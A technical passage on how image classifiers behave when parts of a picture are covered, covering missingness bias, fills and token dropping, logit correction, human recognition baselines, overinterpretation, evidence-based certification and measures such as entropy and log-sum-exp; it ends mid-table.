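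Each token represents a fixed square of the image, so token dropping can't follow an arbitrary outline. Jain and colleagues drop every token that the cover touches, which hides more of the image than the cover did. The square on the horn player was 71 pixels wide. Depending on its position, it would touch between 25 and 36 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, and dropping them would hide 6,400 to 9,216 pixels instead of 5,041. A fair comparison would require enlarging the painted square to cover the same area as the dropped tokens.

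Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking for convolutional networks. The network receives the picture and a mask marking the hidden pixels. Before the network applies each filter, the method clears the hidden region and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values. It then updates the mask to show which values depend on visible parts of the picture, and later layers use the updated mask. When the network averages its results over the whole picture near the end, the method corrects for the missing area so that hidden regions don't lower the average.

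The strip along the edge matters because filters near the start of a network respond strongly to sharp edges, and a region of zeros next to a normal picture creates one. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared versions of the method by the area under the accuracy curve, without dividing it by the accuracy on clear pictures as the NAUC does. Averaged over several ways of dividing and hiding the picture, the area was 0.39 for black covers and 0.44 for grey. Layer masking scored 0.45 with zeros along the edge, hardly better than grey, and 0.56 with the neighbouring values.

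The table gives the same measure for patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Network | Order of hiding | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50 | most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| ResNet-50 | least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| ResNet-50, grey patches in training | random | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, grey patches in training | random | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

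The first three rows contain good evidence that the pattern of the patches matters. With black patches, hiding the most important parts first did less harm than hiding parts at random (0.340 against 0.181), the reverse of what should happen. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient patches tend to form one connected area, while random patches form something like a maze. With layer masking, random hiding does less harm, as expected.

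Class entropy supports the same conclusion. Averaged over all levels of occlusion, it was 2.57 for random black patches, equivalent to labels spread evenly over 13 classes. Layer masking raised it to 5.65, equivalent to about 285 classes.

Layer masking also kept ResNet-50's accuracy above 70% with up to half the patches hidden, while Naseer and colleagues' ResNet50 scored 0.1% with half of its patches blackened. The networks and test pictures may differ, but the gap is so large that the missing content probably doesn't explain most of the drop to 0.1%.

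### Preparing the model for covers

A more direct remedy is to train the classifier on covered pictures too. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blackened in each picture, and its labels then changed much less often when they hid patches. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens made almost no difference, since hiding patches already had little effect on its labels.

Retraining produces a different model, however. If the original ResNet-50 labeled the horn "notebook" and a retrained copy labels it "French horn", the copy may be more useful in practice, but it doesn't explain the original output.

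The benefit may also depend on the fill used in training. The EfficientNet in the table, which was trained with grey patches, scored 0.661 under grey but only 0.252 under black. The ResNet-50 trained with grey patches did well under both, scoring 0.723 under grey and 0.651 under black, though its training recipe also differed from the plain version's in other ways. Many ready-made networks come from recipes that paint grey rectangles over training pictures. A grey cover may therefore be nearly harmless for one ResNet-50 and misleading for another, so the recipe is worth checking before choosing a fill.

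OASIC, a method from Gijzen and colleagues, compares a picture with unobstructed reference photographs, marks whatever looks out of place as an obstruction and paints it grey. It then estimates how much of the picture is hidden and chooses from a set of classifiers, each fine-tuned on pictures with grey covers up to a different maximum size. On photographs of 196 types of car, OASIC's area under the accuracy curve was 18.5 points higher than that of a classifier trained on cars behind foliage, and 23.7 points higher than that of one trained on unobstructed photographs.

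The gain doesn't make grey a neutral fill. The classifiers were trained on the same kind of grey covers used in the test, which probably explains part of the gain. How much is unknown, because Gijzen and colleagues did not paint the obstructions grey for a classifier that hadn't been trained on grey covers. Their tests of a classifier trained on clear photographs suggest that grey may also help because it is less distracting than leaves or rubble.

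The method also has to find the obstruction first, which gets harder as the obstruction grows. AUROC measures this as the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen obstructed pixel higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 0.5. For rubble, AUROC fell from 0.94 when a fifth of the picture was hidden to 0.58 when four fifths were.

### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the picture and the network alone and correct the logits. Their method, MCal, takes the list of logits $z$ for a covered picture and computes

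$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The list $b$ raises or lowers each class's logit by a fixed amount, and the matrix $W$ rescales the logits and lets one class's logit affect another's. A formula of this form is called affine. MCal fits $W$ and $b$ using pairs of pictures, one uncovered and one covered. It adjusts them so that the corrected output for the covered picture moves towards the label that the network gave the uncovered one. If that label was wrong, MCal learns to reproduce the mistake.

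With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, and Sridhar and colleagues report that their runs took no more than five seconds. The fitting problem has no false optimum where the search could get stuck. With 1,000 classes there are just over a million numbers, and the correction may overfit its examples. In that case they suggest rescaling each class separately, which needs far fewer numbers. They also recommend a separate correction for each level of occlusion, because the bias changes as more of the picture is hidden. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number, can't correct this bias because it never changes which class comes first.

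They tested MCal on medical pictures, text and tables of measurements. On one of the three collections of medical pictures, MCal reduced the bias $B$ from 0.170 to 0.009, while replacing black with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097. Retraining the network on covered pictures gave values between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three collections, so MCal is competitive with retraining, which takes much more computation. MCal needs the logits for both versions of many pictures, so it can't be used with a service that returns only a label.

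### Do vision transformers avoid the bias?

Missingness bias can affect vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, although the results for ViT-S might suggest otherwise. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly labelled a whole brain scan "tumor". When they blackened patches that should not have mattered, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. More generally, blackening patches made "healthy" more common even when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

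The two studies are consistent, because Jain and colleagues got their best results by dropping tokens, whereas the brain-scan network was given black patches. In their appendix, Jain and colleagues report more bias in ViT-S with black patches than with dropped tokens. Using a transformer therefore does not protect against this bias if the tester paints over the picture in the usual way.

Black may be an especially poor fill for brain scans, which already have black backgrounds. A black patch could look like an ordinary part of a scan with nothing abnormal in it, leading the network to label the scan "healthy". This explanation is untested, and the network may instead have relied on tissue that people consider irrelevant. Repeating the test with a mid-grey fill in the same places would help distinguish between these explanations.

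Even token dropping may not always work. Sridhar and colleagues modified their transformer to leave hidden patches out of its calculations, following Jain and colleagues. On the collection where MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, token dropping reduced it only to 0.150. Some of the remaining bias may be a reasonable response to lost content, since hiding a tumour should change the label.

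The result still casts doubt on a claim by Kang and colleagues that an input with dropped tokens stays within the model's natural input space. An input of 98 tokens is new to a transformer that always received 196 in training. The model may still work well, as ViT-S did on ImageNet, but this has to be tested for each model. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the pictures and the network's design.

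### What a successful correction reveals about the model

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from MCal's success that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs. If so, information about the object survived inside the model and only the final scores were skewed. There is a sound argument for this, because MCal receives only the logits, not the picture. If it recovers the right label for new pictures more often than chance, the logits must still contain information that distinguishes the classes.

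Suppose a network gives one covered scan a logit of 5 for "healthy" and 4 for "tumor", and another scan 7 and 2. It labels both "healthy". Lowering every "healthy" logit by 2 gives 3 and 4 for the first scan and 5 and 2 for the second, so the first label changes to "tumor" and the second stays "healthy". If only the first scan shows a tumor, both labels are now correct. The correction works because the scans had different logits even when they had the same label. If both scans had produced 5 and 4, any correction based on the logits alone would have given them the same label.

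A fall in $B$ is much weaker evidence. Suppose a network has four classes, and its logits for covered pictures are random noise plus a constant advantage for "healthy". Removing the constant would spread the labels evenly and could bring $B$ down to zero, but only a quarter of the labels would be right, the same as guessing. The correction should therefore be judged by accuracy on pictures that weren't used to fit it. Sridhar and colleagues describe the accuracy with MCal as comparable to the original in one place and as better at every level of occlusion in another. This is some evidence that information survived, but less than the large fall in $B$ might suggest.

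The surviving information may not be about the object. A correction could restore "basketball" because the logits still reflect the court. One way to check is to cover the object completely with a rectangle and apply the correction again. If the right label still comes back, the surroundings are enough to produce it.

A failed correction is just as hard to interpret. The layers before the logits may still hold information about the object that the last layer doesn't pass on, or the logits may hold it in a form that an affine formula can't extract.

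Much of the damage seems to start in the early layers, where filters respond to the edges of the cover. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, applying layer masking only to the first two of ResNet-50's main groups of layers raised the average score from 0.39 with black covers to 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the full method. Even if MCal can undo some of the damage at the output, that doesn't show that the damage began there.

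A tester could fit a correction on other photographs with the same grey square, then apply it to the photograph of the horn player. If "French horn" became the top label again, the square's usual effect on the logits would be enough to explain the change to "notebook". The tester would still need the version with the whole horn covered to find out whether the restored label depended on the horn or on the man holding it.

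## Judging what the visible part still shows

Covering part of a picture removes evidence, even when the cover's colour and outline add none. Before calling a changed label an error, a tester needs to know which label the visible pixels support. The original photograph's label isn't enough to decide this, because it describes the whole picture, including pixels the classifier no longer receives.

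The visible part may still be enough to identify the object, as when the bell of a French horn is in view. The classifier should then give "French horn" a high probability, and "notebook" is an error regardless of the confidence assigned to it.

The visible part may instead be ambiguous, like the damaged number that could be 41 or 11. High confidence in any one class is then a mistake, even if that class turns out to be correct. If the cover hides everything, the only basis for a prediction is how common each class is.

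Finally, the visible part may show a different object on the classifier's list. When Zeiler and Fergus hid a Pomeranian's face and left its tennis ball in view, "tennis ball" was a justified answer.

### When an even split is the right answer

Suppose that two equally common species of bird look the same except for their tails. In photographs, the tail looks forked in 95% of birds of species A and, because of odd angles and worn feathers, in 5% of birds of species B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of species A given the visible evidence $v$:

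$$P(A \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(v \mid A)\,P(A) + P(v \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

$P(A)$ is how common species A is, here 0.5, and $P(v \mid A)$ is how often a bird of species A looks like this. The head, wings and body are equally likely under both species, so they cancel out. With a forked tail in view, the probability of species A is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 95%. If a cover hides the tail, everything still visible cancels out, and the probability is 50%.

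An ideal classifier's confidence should therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.50. Its margin should fall from ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9 logits, to zero, where the slightest difference between the two logits decides the label. Over 1,000 such photographs, half of each species, no classifier would get more than 500 right on average. One that kept reporting 0.95 would also get about 500 right, so accuracy alone would not distinguish it from the ideal classifier, but it would report 0.95 confidence in its 500 or so errors.

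An even split is correct only when the two species are equally common. If species A is three times as common as species B, the probability of species A with the tail hidden is 75%. The calculation also assumes that the cover is unrelated to the species. That holds for a square that a tester places, but if one species tends to perch deep in foliage, the leaves in front of the bird are also evidence of its species.

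### What people can recognise

Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so researchers often compare classifiers with people. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* that even an optimal model may lose accuracy when part of an object is hidden. They used human performance to estimate how much of that loss is unavoidable.

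Twenty people each labelled 200 of the study's video crops, drawn from a set of 552 that had eight crops for each of 23 classes at every level of real occlusion. A session took about an hour, or 18 seconds per picture. Few people can keep 23 classes in mind, so the participants narrowed the choice by answering a series of questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal. Kassaw and colleagues excluded blurred and very small pictures, and dropped the two people who did worst compared with others who saw the same pictures.

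The remaining people were right 94.7% of the time when nothing was hidden, 86.2% when up to half of the object was hidden and 80.0% when more than half was. The best network, a Swin-B transformer also trained on blended pairs of pictures, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. From the clearest group to the most hidden, accuracy fell by 14.7 points for people and 16.8 for the network. If people's accuracy is a fair guide to what the visible part still shows, most of the network's fall was unavoidable. The 2.8-point gap between them in the most hidden group is about five pictures out of 184, too few to conclude much from.

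The type of cover made more difference. Kassaw and colleagues painted solid grey boxes or grey grids and slanting lines over clear pictures, and asked five more people to label 50 pictures each. With 70% to 90% of the object hidden, the network did about as well as people when the cover was a solid box, but about 9 points worse when it was grids and lines. In a second test, scattered squares up to 4 pixels wide also reduced the network's accuracy more than people's, while 16-pixel squares made little difference to the gap. Swin processes pictures in patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so very fine covers may affect nearly every patch, whereas larger ones hide some patches and leave others untouched. When people can identify an object through a grid, enough of it is still visible to recognise, so a network's error on the same picture can't be put down to too much being hidden.

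In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for only 25 to 150 milliseconds, with randomly chosen parts of each object visible. People named the right category 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with about 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing. They did better when a black surface appeared to cover the missing parts than when those parts were simply absent, although the edges of such a cover may mislead a network.

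When a noise pattern immediately followed the picture, people did much worse on partly visible objects, but they did worse on whole objects only at the shortest viewing times. Tang and colleagues conclude that completing a partly hidden object probably takes extra processing, in which signals pass back and forth within the visual system.

They also trained a simple classifier on features of whole objects computed by AlexNet, an early convolutional network, then tested it on the partial objects. It did about as well as people on whole objects but worse at every level of visibility below 40%. Later networks such as ResNet-50 had the same weakness. Further training on the whole objects didn't help AlexNet, but adding feedback connections did. The transformer in the video-crop study came much closer to people, but the two studies used different pictures and viewing times, so they don't show how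 much of the gap has closed.

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues tested how little of a photograph people need to see to recognise what it shows. They asked about 14,000 people online to name fragments of photographs, with no time limit. They kept cropping a recognisable fragment or reducing its resolution until fewer than half of viewers could name it. Recognition dropped suddenly at that point. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), the share of people who were right fell by an average of 0.71 between the smallest recognisable fragments and slightly reduced versions of them. The drop was only 0.14 for machine vision systems tested on the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on features that the machines lacked.

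*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* challenges this conclusion because people's answers had determined the fragments. It repeated the search with a network called BagNet-33, using the network's own probabilities to choose which fragments to keep. The network's probability for the correct class dropped by 0.99 on average, and for a picture of glasses it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. The human and network figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a share of people and the second is a single network's probability. Still, the network also had a smallest recognisable fragment, though it differed from people's.

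If people who see only the partly covered picture can reliably name the object, the visible part is enough to identify it. But if they can't, that doesn't prove the visible part is insufficient, because it may still contain differences in texture or colour that a network can use.

Human answers also depend on what the viewer has already seen. Casile (2025) reports an experiment in which 12 epilepsy patients named greyscale pictures after seeing each one for one second. Once they had seen the complete objects, they quickly learned to recognise fragments that they had been unable to identify. The fragments had not changed, so the new answers depended on memory. A tester who has just painted a square over a horn has also seen the complete picture, and is therefore a poor judge of what the covered version shows.

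A better check is to show the covered picture to ten people who have not seen the original, with no time limit, and ask which of the listed classes it could be. If nearly all name only "French horn", the visible part is still enough to identify the horn. If most name both "French horn" and "trombone", the picture is probably ambiguous. If they name a music stand, the classifier may have labelled the stand instead. If the classes are bird species, the ten people should know birds, because novices may disagree over a picture that is clear to an expert.

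The votes are only rough estimates of the probabilities. If ten people were each equally likely to choose either of two classes, they would still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

### Confidence in pixels that people can't interpret

A classifier can also assign a high confidence score based on parts of a picture in which people recognise nothing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*.

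To find such pixels, they worked backwards from the whole picture. Their program replaced one pixel at a time with the average value over all pictures and recorded the probability of the predicted class. It permanently removed the pixel that mattered least, then repeated the search among those that remained. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

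Here $f_c(x_S)$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ when only the pixels in $S$ are visible, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.99.

Carter and colleagues first applied this to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, so removing them one by one takes about half a million forward passes. For the larger ImageNet pictures, they used gradients, which estimate the effect of every pixel at once, and removed pixels in batches.

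On CIFAR-10, classifiers could reach 99% confidence from less than 5% of a picture on average. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every picture, about 51 pixels, and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they also kept a random 5%. The table gives the accuracy of three networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole pictures | whole pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
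| whole pictures | selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| whole pictures | random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Average confidence was slightly higher on the selected pixels than on the whole pictures. Four people who tried to label 100 pictures from the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown whole pictures and 10% for guessing.

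On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels lay near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

The search kept whatever pixels preserved the network's original label, so the second row of the table is less surprising than it looks. The selected pixels also worked poorly for other networks. One ResNet18 got 94.8% right on the pixels selected for it, but another ResNet18 with a different random starting point got only 25.8% right on the same pixels. Some of what the search found must therefore be specific to one network. The flat value that now fills most of each picture may also contribute.

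A confident answer based on the selected pixels need not be a mistake, because those pixels may carry real information about the class. Carter and colleagues think they do. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these did about as well on new pictures as networks trained on whole ones (the fourth row). On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy after training on 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.5% after training on whole pictures.

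They argue that the reliance is still a fault, because a pattern can run through a whole dataset for reasons unrelated to the object. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had put there when they already suspected cancer. Such a classifier can do well on every test picture from the same source and fail on pictures from elsewhere.

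This is a good argument, but the retraining evidence for it has a weakness. The search decided which pixels to keep using scores from the original network, which had access to the whole picture. The positions of those pixels could therefore reveal the original label to a new network, even if their colours contained little information. For example, if the search tended to keep the bottom row for "ship" and the top row for "bird", a new network could learn this rule without using the colours.

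Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on them were still right 50% to 54% of the time, so even 51 random pixels contain a good deal of information about the class. It is unknown how much of the 92% depends on how the pixels were selected. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the retrained networks had a whole training set of such pictures, while the people had no practice with them.

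Bayes' rule helps distinguish reasonable use of context from overinterpretation. Blue sky is evidence for "aeroplane" if aeroplanes often appear against blue sky. It is also evidence for "bird" and "ship", so sky alone can't justify a confidence of 0.99 unless something about its colour or texture rules those out. Even then, the evidence holds only if the new pictures come from the same kind of source as the training pictures.

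The first of two remedies Carter and colleagues tried was to average the outputs of several networks, which raised accuracy and increased the number of pixels needed for a given confidence. They treat the need for more pixels as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people identified images more accurately when more of the selected pixels were visible. But averaging networks that respond to different pixels is almost bound to increase the number needed, so the increase doesn't prove that the average depends on the object.

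The other remedy was to set a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but rose by 5 to 6 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged versions. This also increased the number of pixels needed to classify a picture. A network trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier, still showed overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues conclude that neither remedy can replace better training data.

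### Requiring visible evidence for each answer

A system can also identify the visible parts first and give a label only if those parts rule out every other class. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What You See Is What You Certify*, mainly on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated pictures of 50 bird species. Each species has a unique combination of five parts, such as the beak, wing and tail, and a table lists which variant of each part every species has.

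Their method, OCVE, locates each part, cuts it out of the picture and uses a separate small network to identify its variant from that crop alone. If it can't find the part, or the small network's confidence is too low, it marks the part as unseen. It then works out the set of compatible classes:

$$D(O) = \{\, y : \hat{v}_g \in C_g(y) \text{ for every } g \in O \,\}$$

$O$ is the set of parts OCVE has identified, $\hat{v}_g$ is the variant it found for part $g$, and $C_g(y)$ is the set of variants the table allows for species $y$. $D(O)$ therefore contains every species that no identified part rules out. If only one species is left, OCVE certifies it as the answer. Otherwise it abstains or returns the whole set.

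In one picture, a bird of species 3 had no visible tail. Its other parts fitted species 3 and species 22, so OCVE abstained. A joint network, which identifies all five parts from the whole picture, reported a tail anyway and certified species 22. The situation is the same as in the example with the two tails, except that the set {3, 22} doesn't show how likely each species is. The set would be the same even if species 3 were a hundred times as common.

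To test this systematically, Ngo and colleagues took pictures in which the visible parts identified the species, then painted over a part needed to identify it. A network that still committed to a single species had to rely on something that wasn't visible. None of the species appeared in the training pictures, so the networks knew these combinations of parts only from the table. The experiment used three selections of such species, with about 780 pictures for each.

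The table shows how often each method still named a single species. It also shows the share of certified answers that were wrong in a broader test, which used pictures of the absent species without the added covers.

| Method | How it identifies the parts | Committed with the decisive part hidden | Wrong among certified answers | Share of pictures certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCVE | each part from its own crop | 2.3% | 0.4% | 52% |
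| Pooled features | shared network, then averages within each part's outline | 17% | 13.8% | 37% |
| Joint network | all parts from the whole picture | 60% | 93.3% | 46% |

Judging the joint network by its confidence helped only partly. Ngo and colleagues set a threshold that allowed a 1% error rate on familiar species, but the network's confidence still exceeded it in 31% of the pictures with the decisive part hidden. A confidence threshold that seems safe on ordinary pictures can therefore let through many answers that the visible evidence doesn't support.

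OCVE abstained on nearly half of the pictures in the broader test, which was not necessarily overcautious, because 41% of them lacked at least one part. In a separate test on familiar species, even identifying every visible part correctly narrowed the choice to one species for only 30% of birds with missing parts, compared with 97% of complete birds.

The 93.3% figure partly reflects the joint network's training labels, which gave a variant for every part, including parts the picture didn't show, and so encouraged the network to infer them from the rest of the bird. After the network was retrained on visible parts only and a check was added that each part was present, 60% of its certified answers were still wrong. The same changes reduced errors from 33% to 5.6% for five separate networks that each received the whole picture. Training a classifier to name parts that aren't visible seems to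 cause some of the errors, but not all of them.

Ngo and colleagues also counted how many identified parts ruled out the closest rival species. Of the 3,529 certified answers where only one part did, 22 were wrong, compared with none of the 1,195 where two or more did. This makes sense because, if the table is correct, an answer can be wrong only when there is a mistake about every part that should have ruled it out. But there were few errors, and the birds with two or more such parts also tended to have more parts visible, which may explain some of the difference.

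The method did much worse on photographs of real traffic signs. When the signs combined familiar elements in new ways, 67% of its certified answers were wrong, mostly because it misidentified the pictogram. Where exactly two elements ruled out the closest rival, all 29 answers for these new signs were wrong, and in 16 of them a single network had misidentified both the pictogram and the text. A second piece of evidence adds little when the same mistake can produce both. The method also depends on an accurate table. On FunnyBirds, replacing 5% of the table's entries with wrong variants raised the share of wrong certified answers from 0.5% to 4.4%.

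Evidence that fits the chosen class may also fit other classes, so it also matters whether the evidence rules them out. Ngo and colleagues certified a species when at least two identified parts agreed with it, without checking whether those parts also fit other species. Although the parts had been identified almost perfectly, 15.4% of the certified answers were wrong.

A tester can apply the same check to a partly covered photograph by hand. For "French horn", the tester lists similar instruments among the classes, such as "trombone" and "cornet", and looks for visible details that rule them out. A curved brass tube is not enough, because all three instruments have one.

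## Reading the scores behind a changed label

A classifier's full list of scores shows whether similar classes, such as "trombone" for a French horn, come close to the winning label.

These scores hold a lot of information about the picture. Teterwak and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained an image generator to rebuild ImageNet photographs from a classifier's logits. The rebuilt pictures kept most of the colours, textures and backgrounds, even for photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the network had represented those photographs well but had drawn the boundaries between classes in the wrong places. They also ran rebuilt pictures through a network trained to resist adversarial changes. This network gave the rebuilt picture the same label as the original 54%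 of the time when it had labelled the original correctly, and 35% of the time when it had not. The difference may arise because mislabelled photographs lie closer to a boundary, where a small change can alter the label.

### Five measures of one output

The table shows invented logits from a classifier with five classes. The first column of numbers is for an uncovered photograph of a horn player. The other three show possible outputs when covering part of the photograph changes the label to "notebook".

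| | Uncovered | Weak guess | Split | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "French horn" | 9.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Logit of "notebook" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Logit of "trombone" | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit of "desk" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Logit of "envelope" | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Confidence | 99% | 31% | 52% | 99% |
| Margin | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Entropy | 0.05 | 1.57 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
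| Largest logit | 9.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 9.01 | 3.17 | 8.65 | 7.01 |

Entropy measures how widely an output spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities in a single output, while class entropy, the measure of missingness bias, applies the same formula to the labels of many pictures. The value $e^H$ is the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy. It is 4.8 for the weak guess, 2.1 for the split and 1.05 for the confident error.

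Log-sum-exp combines all the logits into one number:

$$L = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$L$, the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest. It rises further above the largest logit as more classes have logits near it. Liu, Owens and colleagues call $-L$ the energy in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). $L$ also depends on the number of classes. If every logit is zero, $L$ is 1.6 with five classes and 6.9 with 1,000.

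The measures can disagree. The weak guess has a larger margin than the split but a lower confidence, because more classes share the remaining probability. The disagreement can be much larger with 1,000 classes. If two classes have a probability of 0.5 each, the margin is zero and the entropy is 0.69. If one class has 0.5 and the other 999 share the rest evenly, the confidence is still 0.5, but the margin is 6.9 and the entropy is 4.15. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses "softmax confidence" for either the largest probability or the entropy, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

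A split between two classes can mean that the picture contains both, rather than that it is ambiguous. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, classified by a network that has only those two classes. The network's response to each animal might justify a score of 0.9, but softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so the output is 0.5 for each. The split in the table could likewise come from a photograph that shows both a horn and something resembling a notebook.

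What counts as low confidence also depends on how the network was trained. *Maximum-Entropy Fine-Grained Classification* (2018) describes a training method that rewards spread-out probabilities, and reports that GoogLeNet's average confidence on photographs of 200 bird species was 0.34 with this method and 0.77 without it. A confidence of 0.34 would therefore be typical of the network trained with this method but unusually low for the one trained without it.

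### What softmax discards

Adding the same number $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_i}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logits (12, 10, 2) and (2, 0, −8) differ by 10 in every class. Both give the first class 88% confidence and the second 12%, with almost nothing for the third, but their log-sum-exp values are 12.1 and 2.1. Confidence therefore shows how a class's score compares with the others, but not whether the scores are high or low overall.

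The relation between the measures makes this explicit. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, then

$$\ln(\text{confidence}) = z_{\max} - L$$

A constant added to every logit raises both terms on the right equally, so their difference doesn't change. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that softmax keeps the order of the classes within a picture but can change how pictures compare with each other. In the table, the confident error has higher confidence than the split (99% to 52%) but a smaller top logit (7.0 to 8.0).

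The amount added to the logits can vary from picture to picture without changing the probabilities, as long as it is the same for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that all its logits depended strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer, while the probabilities stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the logit for "French horn" could conclude that this corner was important, although it had no effect on the choice of class. Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits "meaningless on their own" in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

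Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the probabilities. Halving logits of (12, 10, 2) to (6, 5, 1) lowers the first class's probability from 88% to 73%, although the order of the classes stays the same. Temperature scaling rescales logits in this way.

### Giving the raw level a reference

The overall level of the logits may still carry information. Liu and colleagues compare a picture from CIFAR-10, the dataset their network was trained on, with one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The confidence was nearly the same for both, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the log-sum-exp of the logits was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the SVHN picture.

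A value of 7.11 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the values of familiar pictures that have gone through the same network. Liu and colleagues choose their cut-off so that a large share of such pictures lie above it. For the horn player, a tester could run a few hundred uncovered photographs that the network labels correctly and sort their log-sum-exp values. If 95% of them exceed 10, a covered photograph at 12.1 is ordinary, while one at 2.1 is unusually low. Typical values for another network might lie between 1 and 4, which would make 12.1 unusual.

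Liu and colleagues argue that training raises log-sum-exp for familiar pictures, but it can do so only indirectly. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits doesn't affect it, and it doesn't fix their overall level. Training does widen the lead of the correct class, which raises log-sum-exp relative to the average logit. Whether the raw level is useful is therefore something to test for each network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) finds that the ranking of confidence, largest logit and log-sum-exp as signs of an unfamiliar input varies from one network to the next.

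The level of the logits can also change for reasons that have little to do with the object. The more Teterwak and colleagues brightened pictures, the larger the constant they had to add to their robust network's logits to recover the original values. The effect was weaker in a standard ResNet-152. Changes in sharpness also shifted the logits of both networks, though far more in the robust one.

A black cover darkens a picture and a blurred one softens it, so either could shift every logit without adding evidence for any class. A second reference set, made up of other photographs with the same fill over the same area, can show whether this has happened. If the horn player's log-sum-exp is low compared with the uncovered photographs but typical of the covered ones, the drop is probably a general effect of the cover.

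### Falling and rising logits

When a label changes, the old class's logit may have fallen, the new class's may have risen, or both. To find out which, a tester first removes any shift common to all the classes by subtracting the average logit from each class's logit.

Subtracting the average score from each class's score works well with 1,000 classes, because a fall of 8 in one class lowers the average by only 0.008. With five classes, the same fall lowers the average by 1.6, so every other class appears to rise by that amount. With two classes, a fall in one looks the same as an equal rise in the other.

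Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging pixel-removal tests by probabilities or accuracy, not by logit changes alone. Centred logits address the concern behind this advice because they depend only on the probabilities. A tester can calculate centred logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm. This works even for a service that returns only probabilities, as long as it returns all of them and doesn't round the small ones to zero.

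The next table shows two invented examples of a label changing as a cover hides more of a photograph. The classifier has 1,000 classes, and the scores for the 998 not shown stay near zero. The last column for each photograph gives the top label and its confidence.

| Share of picture hidden | Photograph A: "French horn" | A: "notebook" | A: label | Photograph B: "French horn" | B: "notebook" | B: label |
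|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
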